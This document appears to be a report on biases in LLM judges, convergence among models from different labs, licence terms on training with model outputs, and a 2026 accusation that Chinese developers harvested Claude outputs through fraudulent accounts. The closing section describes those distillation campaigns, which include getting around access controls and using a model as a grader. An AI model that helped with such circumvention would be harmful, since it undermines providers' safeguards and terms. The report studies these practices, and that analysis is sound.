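All four judges favoured their own families, by margins ranging from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma, with an average of 6.7. Controlling for human verdicts on a subset of the answers did not reduce the effect. Their relatives' text was also more predictable to the judges, which gave its tokens about twice the probability, on average, of tokens in other families' text. Controlling for this difference in predictability cut the estimated family effect by 61%. Judges may therefore favour text that is familiar to them, although the researchers caution that something else could make an answer both more predictable and better liked.

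The order of the answers was a bigger problem for the judges than family preference. Swapping the two answers changed 55.4% of verdicts overall and 78.8% of Gemma's. The researchers counted these reversals as ties, so the reversals can't have created the family preference and may well have hidden some of it.

### Medical answers and story ingredients

Two later studies seem to contradict each other. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba answer 620 questions that doctors had asked in the course of their work. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told who had written them. For each answer, the researchers calculated

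bias = (average rank from the seven other judges) − (rank from its own model)

All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. The bias was largest for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at 2.94 places, and smallest for Qwen3.8 27B, at 0.32. Counting only how often a judge ranked its own answer above its rivals' would have been a misleading measure of bias. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answer above 99.4% of its rivals, but its bias was only 0.97 places because the other judges usually ranked Opus first too. Qwen3.5 122B placed its own answer above 30.2% of its rivals and still had a bias of 0.73.

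If all eight judges gave the same ranking, their win rates would have to average 50%, because one model's win would be another's loss. The actual average was about 65%. The judges can't all be right about their own answers, so this is good evidence of favouritism somewhere in the group, even though the doctors' review of the answers was incomplete.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested LLM judges without using any text the models had written. Ten models each chose 20 ingredients for a story from a prepared list of 200 sentences, and did this 30 times. Each model then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without being told which model had made them. Seven of the ten gave their own selections a higher average score than the other models' selections, but the models with the largest gaps had often made selections that nearly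 every judge scored highly.

After adjusting for the quality of the selections and the harshness of the judges, the researchers found a self-preference of 0.18 points across all ten judges. It fell to 0.003 when they excluded two judges that gave almost every selection the same scores. A different analysis that let the bias vary between judges also found no significant average effect among the ten. The finding of no self-preference therefore depends on the choice of method, though the choice is a reasonable one. The bias varied considerably between judges, so some may favour themselves and others do the reverse even though the average is near zero.

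The two studies are compatible if judges mainly respond to features of their own writing, such as length, layout, tone and choice of evidence. A medical answer has all of these, whereas a list of ready-made sentences has almost none. The models' selections did differ enough for a classifier to identify which model had made a selection about half the time, compared with 10% by chance. However, these differences apparently did not lead judges to favour their own selections.

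The medical measure also counts cases where a judge ranks its own answers higher because they are written in a style it likes. A judge that likes detailed caveats and writes many of them will rank its own answers higher than other judges do, but it would do the same for a rival's answer full of caveats. Some people may not call this self-preference, but the distinction makes little difference to a developer who trains on the verdicts, because training pushes the model toward the judge's style either way.

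### Hiding names and changing the criteria

Chae and colleagues also told judges that a selection was "your own selection" or came from "another language model", whether or not this was true. The "own" label raised scores by an average of 0.43 points compared with the other label, and it raised them for all ten judges. When the test used research proposals instead of story ingredients, the label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but slightly lowered feasibility scores.

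In the medical study, by contrast, revealing which model had written each answer on 200 questions slightly reduced the average bias, from 1.24 places to 1.15. This may be because the name "GPT-5.6 Sol" identifies a judge's own answer only if the judge knows it is GPT-5.6 Sol. Models often get their own names wrong, as the experiments on identity showed, but a judge doesn't need to know its name to understand "your own selection". Hiding authorship does no harm and makes particular sense where a model reviews its own drafts. But nearly all of the bias in the medical study was present when the names were hidden.

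Detailed grading criteria didn't help much either. Ansari and colleagues normally gave the judges five criteria, including accuracy and completeness. When they removed these for 100 questions, the bias stayed about the same, at 1.26 places. They also cite Pombal and colleagues, who found that self-preference persists even when judges only answer yes or no to objective criteria. Yang and colleagues had more success with separate comparisons on each quality, so the form of the question may matter more than the wording of the criteria.

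### Outside judges and mixed panels

A developer can also exclude judges related to any model under test. This avoids self-preference and the most obvious kind of family preference, and is probably the best precaution when comparing only a few models. It is harder to apply to models with undisclosed teachers. A judge from another company may have learned from the same teacher as the model it is judging, or may make similar mistakes for other reasons.

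Leaderboards compare so many models that almost every capable judge is related to at least one of them, which is one reason to use a panel. Spiliopoulou and colleagues recommend judges from several families when no human ratings are available. A panel dilutes each judge's favouritism but doesn't necessarily remove it. If four judges from different families each give their relatives an extra 6.7 points, a model with one relative on the panel gains 6.7 / 4, or about 1.7 points, over a model with none.

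That could still decide a ranking, because the median gap between neighbouring models was 1.09 points in the snapshot of AlpacaEval 2.0's top ten that Awuni and colleagues examined. Their support scores don't measure quite the same thing as AlpacaEval's win rates, though. They also found that a panel with one judge related to one of the two candidates gave a different outcome from a balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons. Even balanced panels favour established developers, because a new company with no judge of its own will have no relative on the panel unless it has trained its model on another developer's.

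People also use panels because they hope that different judges' mistakes will cancel. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine judges from seven families. The judges had to decide, for example, whether one sentence followed from another, and 100 people had already labelled each question. Kohli estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

effective votes = k / ( 1 + (k − 1) × φ )

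A panel of k judges counts as k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes, where φ is the average correlation between two judges' mistakes. This gives k votes when φ = 0 and one vote when φ = 1. In the main test φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise this above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

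The panel was right on 72.0% of the questions in that test, and the best single judge on 71.8%. In two other tests the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. This comparison slightly favours the best judge, since nobody knows which judge is best until people have labelled the questions. An average member of the panel was right about 67.5% of the time in the main test, so using all nine was better than picking one at random.

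Kohli measured shared mistakes, not favouritism. A mixed panel can offset a GPT judge's preference for GPT models with a Claude judge's preference for Claude models, but it can't offset a preference that all its members share, such as one for long answers. In the medical study, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank about 1.3 places better, slightly more than the average self-preference.

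### What reaches the trained model

These experiments mostly measure judges' verdicts, and they leave largely open how much of a judge's bias survives in a model trained on those verdicts. The closest evidence is a smaller experiment by Li and colleagues. GPT-4o and Gemini compared existing answers, and each judge's choices were used to train a separate student by direct preference optimisation. The preference leakage score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% when students learned from text the judges had written. If the effect was the same for both students, each would win about 52.6% of contests with the other under its own judge and 47.4% under the other's judge.

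This result suggests that a judge passes on some of its preferences, though much less than a teacher does, but it is a single result from one pair of judges and one small base model. It also doesn't isolate bias, because a student could score higher with a judge by learning its sound standards, its favouritism or both.

The formulas for reward models and the KL anchor give a rough idea of the possible effect. With a family preference of 6.7 points, the judge's relative wins 56.7% of otherwise even contests, which is a reward lead of 0.27 in the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose a reward model learns this lead in full, and the anchor is equally likely to write in the judge's family style or in another. With β = 1, the fully trained model would use the family style in 57% of its answers. Raising β to 3 would increase this to 69%, because in the notation used here it triples the reward's weight and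 so weakens the anchor.

Actual training could fall well short of this if the reward model doesn't pick up the style or if other qualities matter more to the score. It could go further if a developer repeats the process with the same judge and moves the anchor each time. To test this directly, researchers could train copies of one model, each on verdicts from one of two judges that agree equally well with people but come from different families. People would then compare the copies' style and opinions. Neither the medical study nor the study of family preference trained models on its judges' verdicts.

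## Comparisons of deployed models: how alike they are and why

Several studies have found that finished models from different developers resemble one another, as they would if a few reference models shaped many others. But models may also be alike because they learned from the same web pages, or because a question has an obvious answer, so resemblance alone is weak evidence about who trained on whose output.

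### The Artificial Hivemind study

The best-known comparison is *Artificial Hivemind* by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025). They collected 26,070 open-ended questions that people had asked chatbots, such as a request for a joke about electric vehicles. They then had more than 70 models answer 100 of these questions, 50 times per question, with settings that allow plenty of randomness.

To compare answers, they used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two lists a and b is their cosine:

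cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖a‖ is the length of a. Identical answers score 1, and answers to unrelated questions scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

The often quoted figure of 79% concerns repeated answers from the same model. For each model and question, Jiang and colleagues averaged the similarity between all pairs of the model's 50 answers. For the 25 models they discuss in detail, this average was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were less alike, with averages mostly between 0.71 and 0.82. The paper also prints these averages as percentages, so they are easy to confuse with the 79% figure.

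The table gives some of the averages. Where a model meets itself, the figure is for its own repeated answers.

| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

Some answers matched word for word. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two Alibaba models both produced "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." This match is not very surprising, since both models come from the same company. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, shared only phrases, such as "Elevate your iPhone with our" in an advertisement for phone cases.

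Jiang and colleagues also collected 31,250 human ratings and comparisons of answers, with 25 people judging each item. Scores from reward models and LLM judges correlated less strongly with the human ratings where people disagreed or thought the answers were about equally good. Some of this is expected, because correlations shrink when ratings hardly vary and an average of divided opinions is less precise. But a reward model that scores two equally popular answers differently will still train a model to favour one of them.

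### How much similarity is normal

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that answers to unrelated questions are too easy a comparison, because any two sensible answers to the same question share a subject and much of their vocabulary. They instead compared pairs of answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Even among these pairs, between 20% and 32% scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers sorted the ideas.

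Even so, some of the effect remained. In one of the original tests, which used a setting meant to increase variety, 61% of pairs from the same model scored above 0.8, two to three times the rate for different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also tested 15 mostly newer models and got an average same-model similarity of 0.805, so the original measurement holds up, though its meaning is disputed. They most wanted a set of human answers to the same questions, but didn't have one.

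*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from 23 open-weight models with answers written by volunteers. It used 390 questions in 13 languages, with about three human answers per question. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.750, compared with 0.657 for answers from different people. Models were more alike than people in every language except Basque. The models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones, which could affect the comparison. Davey and colleagues checked the effect of length in their same-model results, where it made little difference, but not in the comparison between models.

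One-word answers avoid both problems because they need no embedding and are too short for length to matter. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name one member of each of 96 categories, up to eight times per category. The models answered "oak" 95% of the time when asked for a tree, and "serendipity" 46% of the time when asked to pick a word. For the 20 categories in which psychologists have recorded people's first answers, the most common answer made up an average of 36% of human responses and 69% of model responses. The people were American undergraduates around 2004, and a broader sample would probably have been even more varied. The models' answers are therefore more alike than people's, although the raw scores in *Artificial Hivemind* overstate the similarity.

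### Scores meant to detect distillation

In a paper presented at the 2025 ACL computational linguistics conference, Lee and colleagues tried to infer distillation from such similarities. Alongside their test of contradictory identity claims, they had an LLM judge rate from 1 to 5 how closely each model's answers matched GPT-4o's in style, logic and detail. An earlier version of GPT-4o scored 4.24, Alibaba's Qwen-Max 4.17, DeepSeek-V3 4.10, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 3.74 and Llama 3.1 70B 3.63.

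To check their measure, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on their evaluation data. On one of the three question sets, its score rose from 3.55 after the first pass to 4.22 after the third, so the measure does respond to copying. But a high score doesn't prove copying, because the study had no control group of models known to have learned nothing from GPT-4o. The ranking also depends on the measure. By a count of shared two-word sequences, Microsoft's Phi-4 was closer to GPT-4o than an earlier version of GPT-4o was.

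Together, the two tests can identify models worth investigating. Qwen-Max scored high on both. When tricked into naming another model, it often named Claude, while the open Qwen2.5 models mostly named GPT. But a high score on either test could come from a developer's deliberate choice of teacher or from chatbot text picked up in pretraining.

### The same wrong answers

Shared mistakes are in some ways better evidence of a connection between models than shared correct answers, because a test question usually has one right answer and several wrong ones. The outcome homogenisation ratio, described earlier, measures how often systems fail together. Multiple-choice tests can also show whether they choose the same wrong answer.

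*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) compared 37 models on more than 12,000 questions, 160 of which every model got wrong. If the models had guessed at random among the nine wrong options, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one. On one question all 37 chose the same wrong option, and on six others 36 did.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they shared characteristics or were both accurate. Accurate models may agree more because the questions they still get wrong have an especially tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though neither company has publicly stated a connection. By comparison, two Llama models with a known connection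 agreed on 97%.

More recent models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right.

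Two models can make the same mistake without either having learned it from the other. If an outdated statute appears on a thousand websites, unrelated models will cite it.

### Opinions and lasting differences

There is much less evidence on whether models from different labs share political and moral opinions. Parikh cites Santurkar and colleagues, who found that models' opinions cluster around those of a narrow demographic group, and a dashboard from the Center for AI Safety, which shows models ranking outcomes almost identically when they have to choose between them. Forced choices can exaggerate agreement, as they did in the survey experiments.

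The labs' models clearly disagree on some subjects. Qwen3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 disagreed about Taiwan, and the reward models built on Llama and Gemma disagreed about "Freedom" and "Love".

Models also differ in their ordinary answers. In the table above, GPT-4o's answers are much more similar to one another (0.88) than to Claude's (0.75). Davey and colleagues found the same pattern across their 23 models, with average similarity of 0.857 within a model and 0.750 between models. So a user who wants a fresh idea will usually do better asking another model than asking the same one again.

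Parikh gave each model a score for unusual answers:

score = average of −log₂(share of other models' answers that match)

with a small adjustment for answers no other model gave. If half of the other models' answers match, the score is 1 bit, and if an eighth match, it is 3 bits. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest score, 1.00, and Phi-4 the highest, 5.30. Some of the unusual answers were very steady. Claude Fable 5 named gouda as a cheese in eight tries out of eight, where the usual answer is cheddar. Other models, such as WizardLM-2, were unusual mainly because they chose more randomly, and most of their originality disappeared when Parikh turned the randomness down.

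### Are models growing more alike?

In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. They grouped the models by release date and measured the distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between answers from different companies' models. For unusual uses of everyday objects, the average distance fell from about 0.50 in the earliest group to below 0.40 in the latest. For the 100 questions from *Artificial Hivemind*, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

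The trend went in the same direction in all 1,000 reruns with different models representing each company. Its size is harder to interpret because the researchers compared each list of uses as a single text, so lists becoming more alike in length or layout could also have reduced the distance.

Parikh's results were more mixed. Newer GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models gave more conventional answers than their predecessors, but several of the fifth-generation Claude models gave less conventional ones. When Parikh compared large models only with large models and small with small, there was no clear overall trend. Reasoning before answering may also affect how alike models seem. Of 25 models that let users turn reasoning off, 22 gave more conventional answers with it on, so if newer models reason by default more often, that would make them seem more alike.

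On this evidence, models have probably become somewhat more alike since 2023, at least on some tasks. This increase isn't evidence that distillation is the reason. Patel and colleagues say their method can't account for hidden links such as distillation or shared training data.

### Six explanations

Jiang and colleagues also do not settle why the models are alike. They mention shared data and contamination with model-written text as possible causes and call for further work. At least six explanations are plausible, and they predict different things.

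| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The questions have few good answers | People converge as much as models do, and answers vary more as questions become more open |
| Shared web text | Base models from different labs favour the same answers before post-training |
| AI text in pretraining data | Base models trained on recent web text are more alike than those trained on older text |
| Similar human raters | Models become more alike during training on human comparisons, and labs with different raters diverge |
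| Common judges | Models become more alike when a judge's labels enter training, and share that judge's tastes |
| Direct distillation | A student shares rare answers and odd mistakes with its own teacher more than with other models |

A shortage of good answers explains part of the raw similarity between models, as Schaeffer and colleagues showed, but it can't explain all of it, because people's answers vary much more. Models' answers are also nearly as similar when a question is more open. Jiang and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.80 for questions that at least one person thought had more than 20 reasonable answers, compared with 0.84 for the rest.

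The evidence for shared web text as a cause is stronger. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, gave three base models the opening of a helpful assistant's reply and let them complete a metaphor. Llama, OLMo and Qwen each compared doubt most often to a shadow and language to a bridge. Llama compared time to a river in 87% of its answers, while OLMo and Qwen mostly compared it to a thief. Parikh found that base models already ranked the most popular answer first among about six candidates in 56% to 68% of categories, against 17% by chance. Word frequency alone doesn't explain this, because the most popular answer was the most common word in only 14 of the 96 categories.

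Those base models are all recent, though, so some of the "web text" they share may have come from chatbots. Fortier and colleagues noticed that Qwen needed less prompting than the others before its answers converged, and suggest that it may have seen more assistant-style text. The trend that Patel and colleagues found would also fit this explanation. A proper test would compare base models trained on web pages from before ChatGPT's release with ones trained on later pages. Neither Fortier and colleagues nor Parikh did this.

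In the open models that researchers can check, most of the increase in similarity comes before preference tuning. If raters or judges were the main cause, it should come during preference tuning. Fortier and colleagues found that the answers of Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 were already very similar after instruction tuning, and that later stages added little. Parikh's figures for OLMo 3.1 32B show the same pattern. The share of its answers that matched the most popular one was 23% for the base model, 54% after instruction tuning, 58% after preference tuning and 57% after reinforcement learning. Some of the first increase comes from the model learning to answer questions at all.

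This doesn't rule out an effect from AI judges, because developers also use them to discard answers before instruction tuning. Results from a few open models also may not apply to the leading labs, which may do far more reinforcement learning. Later training can have a large effect. Two DeepSeek models built from the same base scored 1.61 and 3.23 bits for unusual answers, and the later model's answers were less like those of other models. None of these comparisons separates the effect of human raters from that of AI judges.

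Models are also usually trained on a teacher's text during instruction tuning, so the large effect of instruction tuning is what we would expect from distillation. The word "serendipity" may be an example. The OLMo 3.1 base model never produced it in 199 attempts to pick a word, but after instruction tuning the model produced it 14% of the time. Only 395 of the 2.15 million training examples contained the word. In some of those examples, a made-up random-word tool returned "serendipity" more often than any other word.

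In the full results of Jiang and colleagues, answers from Tülu 3 70B and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B assistant, which share a base model, had an average similarity of 0.76. Tülu's similarity to five GPT-4 models was higher, between 0.78 and 0.80. This suggests that the Allen Institute's post-training influenced Tülu's answers more than the shared base model did in this comparison, although Llama's answers were also more varied, which lowers its similarity to every model.

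Fortier and colleagues found convergence without training a model on any answers about the topics they tested. They fine-tuned a Llama base model on about 1,000 examples, including 30 metaphors about other things, and it still came to favour certain metaphors, such as the river. When they added one metaphor comparing time to a sandwich, the model kept writing about rivers. It took five to seven copies of the sandwich metaphor to change that. A single example of a metaphor the model already favoured raised that metaphor's share to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. Teacher models may therefore most easily pass on what a base model already tended to write. However, real distillation uses far more examples, and 30 censored answers about Taiwan were enough to teach a Qwen model to censor.

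Shared rare answers should be the best test of distillation, because common answers have many possible sources. Parikh found that models from the same family shared more rare answers than expected by chance. But none of the 5,460 pairs of models stood out once Parikh accounted for how often each model gave rare answers and how rare they were. With only 96 categories, the test is too weak to rule out a link between two models, and it couldn't identify a particular teacher and student even where one had trained the other.

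Distillation probably adds to a similarity between models that would exist without it. Jiang and colleagues warn that this similarity limits what a developer can gain by using several teachers. A market divided equally between GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 has two effective teachers by the Herfindahl index, but the students of one might write much the same advertisement for phone cases as the students of the other.

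## Licences, terms of service and the dispute over unauthorised distillation

A developer who trains on another company's model may be breaking a contract, although similar answers from the two models rarely prove that this happened. Companies that sell access to the leading closed models generally forbid customers to use them to build competing models, while companies that publish their models' weights tend to allow more. These rules limit which models a law-abiding developer can use as teachers and judges. In 2026 they also became part of a dispute between the United States and China.

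### What the providers allow

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individual users outside most of Europe, let people own the answers they get from ChatGPT but forbid using them to develop models that compete with OpenAI. The terms also forbid extracting answers automatically, so even a permitted training set would take a lot of copying by hand.

Business customers, who can send requests automatically, have a separate agreement with OpenAI. The May 2025 version exempted models that mainly classify or organise data from the ban, as long as the customer didn't distribute or sell them. Customers could also use answers to fine-tune OpenAI's own models through its paid service. A newer version took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms.

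As of late November 2026, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* prohibited customers from using Claude to build a competing product or train a competing model without Anthropic's express approval. Anthropic's help page *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* allows customers to train, for example, tools for sentiment analysis, summarising or search, but not general-purpose chatbots or models for open-ended writing. The same page also prohibits training AI models without written permission and, separately, using Claude's answers as training targets. Either prohibition would seem to rule out the summarising tool.

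Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) are ambiguous in a similar way. They forbid individuals to develop competing products, "including to develop or train" any AI model. This could be a ban on training any model, or only on training models that compete with Anthropic.

Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) prohibit developers from using the service to develop competing models and from trying to replicate the models behind it. Google does not claim ownership of the service's answers.

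Business customers of Grok, the model family that xAI developed and SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI) now sells, face the strictest terms. Under SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), dated 27 October, they own the answers but may not train any AI system on them, competing or not, unless their order form allows it. An earlier version of xAI's *Terms of Service* for individuals prohibited distilling Grok and using it to develop competing models. xAI has also released weights under a licence that forbids using them, or their output, to train other general-purpose models.

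Some providers reserve the right to train chatbots on their models' answers but don't let customers do the same, even though the customers may own those answers. OpenAI and Anthropic may train on individual users' conversations unless the user opts out, and Google may train on conversations from its unpaid services.

Meta, by contrast, has let developers train other models on Llama's output since Llama 3.1, according to its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*. It did not allow this for Llama 2 or Llama 3. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024), a line-by-line comparison of the two licences, dates the change to July 2024. Under Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement*, anyone who trains a model on Llama's output and then distributes it or makes it available must begin the model's name with "Llama". Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* has the same requirement. Companies with more than 700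 million monthly users need a separate licence from Meta.

Several other developers have used standard open-source licences, which contain no ban on training rivals. OpenAI itself used one for gpt-oss in August 2025. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence in January 2025 and said that others could distil it. However, in November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee reported that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

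| Model or service | Terms | May a developer train on its answers? | Duty to name it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, individual use | OpenAI, January 2026 | Yes, if the new model doesn't compete with OpenAI | None |
| OpenAI's business services | OpenAI, May 2025 version | Yes, if the new model doesn't compete or is a private classifier | None |
| Claude, business use | Anthropic, as of November 2026 | Yes, if the new model doesn't compete or Anthropic approves | None |
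| Gemini API | Google, March 2026 | Yes, if the new model doesn't compete with Google's service | None |
| Grok, business use | SpaceXSI, October 2026 | Only if the order form allows it | None in the standard clause |
| Llama 4 | Meta, April 2025 | Yes, but the largest companies need a separate licence | New model's name must begin with "Llama" |
| gpt-oss | Apache 2.0, August 2025 | Yes | None |
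| DeepSeek R1 | MIT, January 2025 | Yes | None |
| Qwen3 | Apache 2.0, April 2025 | Yes | None |
| Kimi K2, from Moonshot AI | Modified MIT, July 2025 | Yes | Very large products must display "Kimi K2" |

Meta's licence requires anyone who uses Llama's output to improve a model to put "Llama" at the start of that model's name. A judge's verdict is output, so the clause, read literally, applies even to a developer who used Llama as one of 16 judges. If two of the judges came with such a clause, the developer could not comply with both.

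Developers have not followed the naming rule uniformly. The full name of Tülu 3 405B, Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-405B, starts with "Llama", but DeepSeek called one of its Llama-based students DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. Meta may have agreed to this or not minded. Both names include "Llama", so users learn more about these models' origins than they do about those of most models.

### When does a model compete?

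Most of the closed providers' bans depend on the word "compete", which the providers leave largely undefined. A general chatbot clearly competes with ChatGPT. A small model that only solves equations might also take business from OpenAI, by giving users answers they would otherwise have paid OpenAI for. On a broad reading, almost any useful language model competes with a company whose product answers questions on every subject.

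This kind of uncertainty can affect people a provider would probably never sue. In 2023 the Stanford group released Alpaca, a research model that had cost a few hundred dollars to make. The group ruled out commercial use, partly because of OpenAI's ban on developing competing models.

The bans also apply to using a model to judge answers. OpenAI restricts the use of output, which includes a verdict that one answer is better than another. Anthropic and Google restrict the use of the service, whether a developer asks for an essay or a grade. GPT-4.1 judged answers for 125,000 of the comparisons used to train one Olmo 3 assistant. Whether OpenAI could object would depend on whether a free research model competes with it and whether OpenAI had given permission.

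### What the law can reach

A provider's most obvious tool is its terms of service, but these bind only the people who agreed to them. A developer can download UltraFeedback, a dataset containing GPT-4's scores, without an OpenAI account and without agreeing to OpenAI's terms. The customer who published GPT-4's output did agree to the terms, but may not have been building a competitor. Anthropic also forbids customers to support someone else's attempt to train a competing model, but it would be hard to show that a person who posted a few answers on a forum was doing that.

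Anthropic's commercial terms limit what it can recover from a customer who distils its models without permission. Neither side can claim lost profits from the other for breaking the agreement, and damages can't exceed the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. For example, if a business paid $150,000 for answers and used them to train a chatbot that earned $50 million, Anthropic could recover at most $150,000 for the breach itself. California law, which governs the contract for customers outside Europe, doesn't let a company limit its liability for fraud or deliberate injury in this way, so a customer who had lied to get an account might owe much more.

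OpenAI's May 2025 agreement puts it in a better position, because OpenAI can claim lost profits when a customer breaks the restrictions on use, and the cap of one year's fees doesn't apply to wilful misconduct. Both companies can also ask for an order to stop the misuse, which would be most useful before training has finished. A judge would find it harder to decide what to do about a finished model trained partly on answers the customer wasn't allowed to use, particularly if others had already downloaded it.

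OpenAI and Anthropic send most disputes to private arbitration, so even a successful claim might not produce a public ruling that other developers could learn from.

Copyright would be more powerful than contract, because it also binds people who never agreed to the terms. But American copyright requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a case about a picture that Stephen Thaler said a machine had made on its own. Text that a model writes without much human contribution therefore probably has no American copyright. OpenAI and Anthropic also assign whatever rights they have in the answers to the customer. Anthropic does so only if the customer complies with its terms, so it might keep the rights in a distiller's answers, though those rights may not exist. The result could differ in Britain or Ireland, whose laws provide for computer-generated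 works.

The lack of copyright in a model's answers might even weaken the contract. Federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims, and courts disagree about when a contract claim is. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), one appeals court enforced a licence that restricted the use of telephone listings, although nobody can own the copyright in a phone number. In 2022 another appeals court rejected a claim by the lyrics site Genius, which had sued Google for copying lyrics in breach of its terms. An AI provider would rely on *ProCD*, where the company had no copyright in the listings but had put effort into collecting them. A distiller would reply that a ban on copying answers is the same kind of restriction Genius had tried to enforce.

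Trade secret law depends more on how the developer got the answers. The federal statute protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A model's weights easily qualify, but it is less clear that answers do if any customer can buy them. The statute allows reverse engineering, or working out how a product functions by studying it, but treats misrepresentation as an improper means of obtaining a secret. An insurance case, *Compulife v. Newman*, may help providers. In 2020 an appeals court held that using a bot to take millions of quotes from a website could amount to misappropriating the database behind them, even though anyone could look up a single quote. By analogy, a million answers might reveal something secret about a model that one answer doesn't.

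Competition law could work against the provider. California law generally voids contracts that stop people from carrying on a lawful business, but for agreements between businesses, the state's Supreme Court held in *Ixchel v. Biogen* (2020) that judges must weigh a restriction's harm to competition against its benefits. A provider would argue that it won't spend billions on a model if a rival can copy its abilities by buying some of its answers. A newcomer would argue that all the leading providers impose similar bans, so it can't avoid them by switching. That argument is serious, but permissively licensed models such as R1 and gpt-oss weaken it. Federal monopoly law is probably less useful to the newcomer, because it requires market power and American courts rarely make companies help their rivals.

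A provider therefore has a stronger legal case if it can prove deception than if it can prove only copying. This helps explain why the accusations of 2026 were mostly about how developers had obtained access.

### Anthropic's accusation

One precedent for the dispute came in December 2023, when The Verge reported that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had used OpenAI's models to develop its own. OpenAI suspended ByteDance's account. ByteDance replied that it had used data from OpenAI's models only early in the project and had since removed it. OpenAI acted after journalists had seen internal ByteDance documents, and most providers can't count on such evidence becoming public.

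On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). The company doesn't offer commercial access to Claude in China.

| Developer | Exchanges | Share of the total | What Anthropic believes it wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1% | Reasoning, grading, and safe wording for censored subjects |
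| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | 21% | Tool use, coding, data analysis, and work with images and computers |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 79% | Coding and tool use |

According to Anthropic, in the smallest of the three campaigns DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against written criteria, so that Claude functioned as a reward model for reinforcement learning. If so, Claude's standards for a good answer could have affected DeepSeek's models even where they copied none of its sentences.

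DeepSeek's report on its V4 models describes a different method: the model in training grades its own answers. The two accounts don't necessarily conflict, because Anthropic didn't say which DeepSeek models its grades had helped to train, and DeepSeek may have changed its method.

DeepSeek also asked Claude for alternatives to politically sensitive questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably did this to train its models to steer conversations away from censored subjects. If so, those models wouldn't be learning Claude's opinions at all. DeepSeek would be using Claude's skill with words to teach them its own policy, and Anthropic's choices about Claude's values would matter much less than DeepSeek's choice of prompts.

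The number of exchanges is a poor measure of influence. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are fewer than the roughly 256,000 answers that GPT-4 scored for UltraFeedback. But a few dozen of the right examples can be enough to pass on a habit, as the experiment with censored answers about Taiwan showed. Many of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges may have been near-duplicates or single steps in long programming tasks.

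Anthropic attributed each campaign to a developer "with high confidence". It described the kinds of evidence it had, including account data that matched particular staff, but didn't publish records that an outsider could check. It also competes with the three developers and used the disclosure to argue for limits on chip exports to China. The accusation may still be true, but a count of exchanges isn't enough to support the claim that the developers' progress depends "in significant part" on American models.

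Anthropic warned that models trained by illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This claim has some support, though less than its wording suggests. A student model can't acquire Anthropic's account monitoring, and it may learn few refusals from answers about coding. But in *Imprinting*, students acquired a cautious teacher's attitude to harm from science and mathematics answers alone. Some of Claude's caution might pass to a student in the same way, even if its developer didn't want it.

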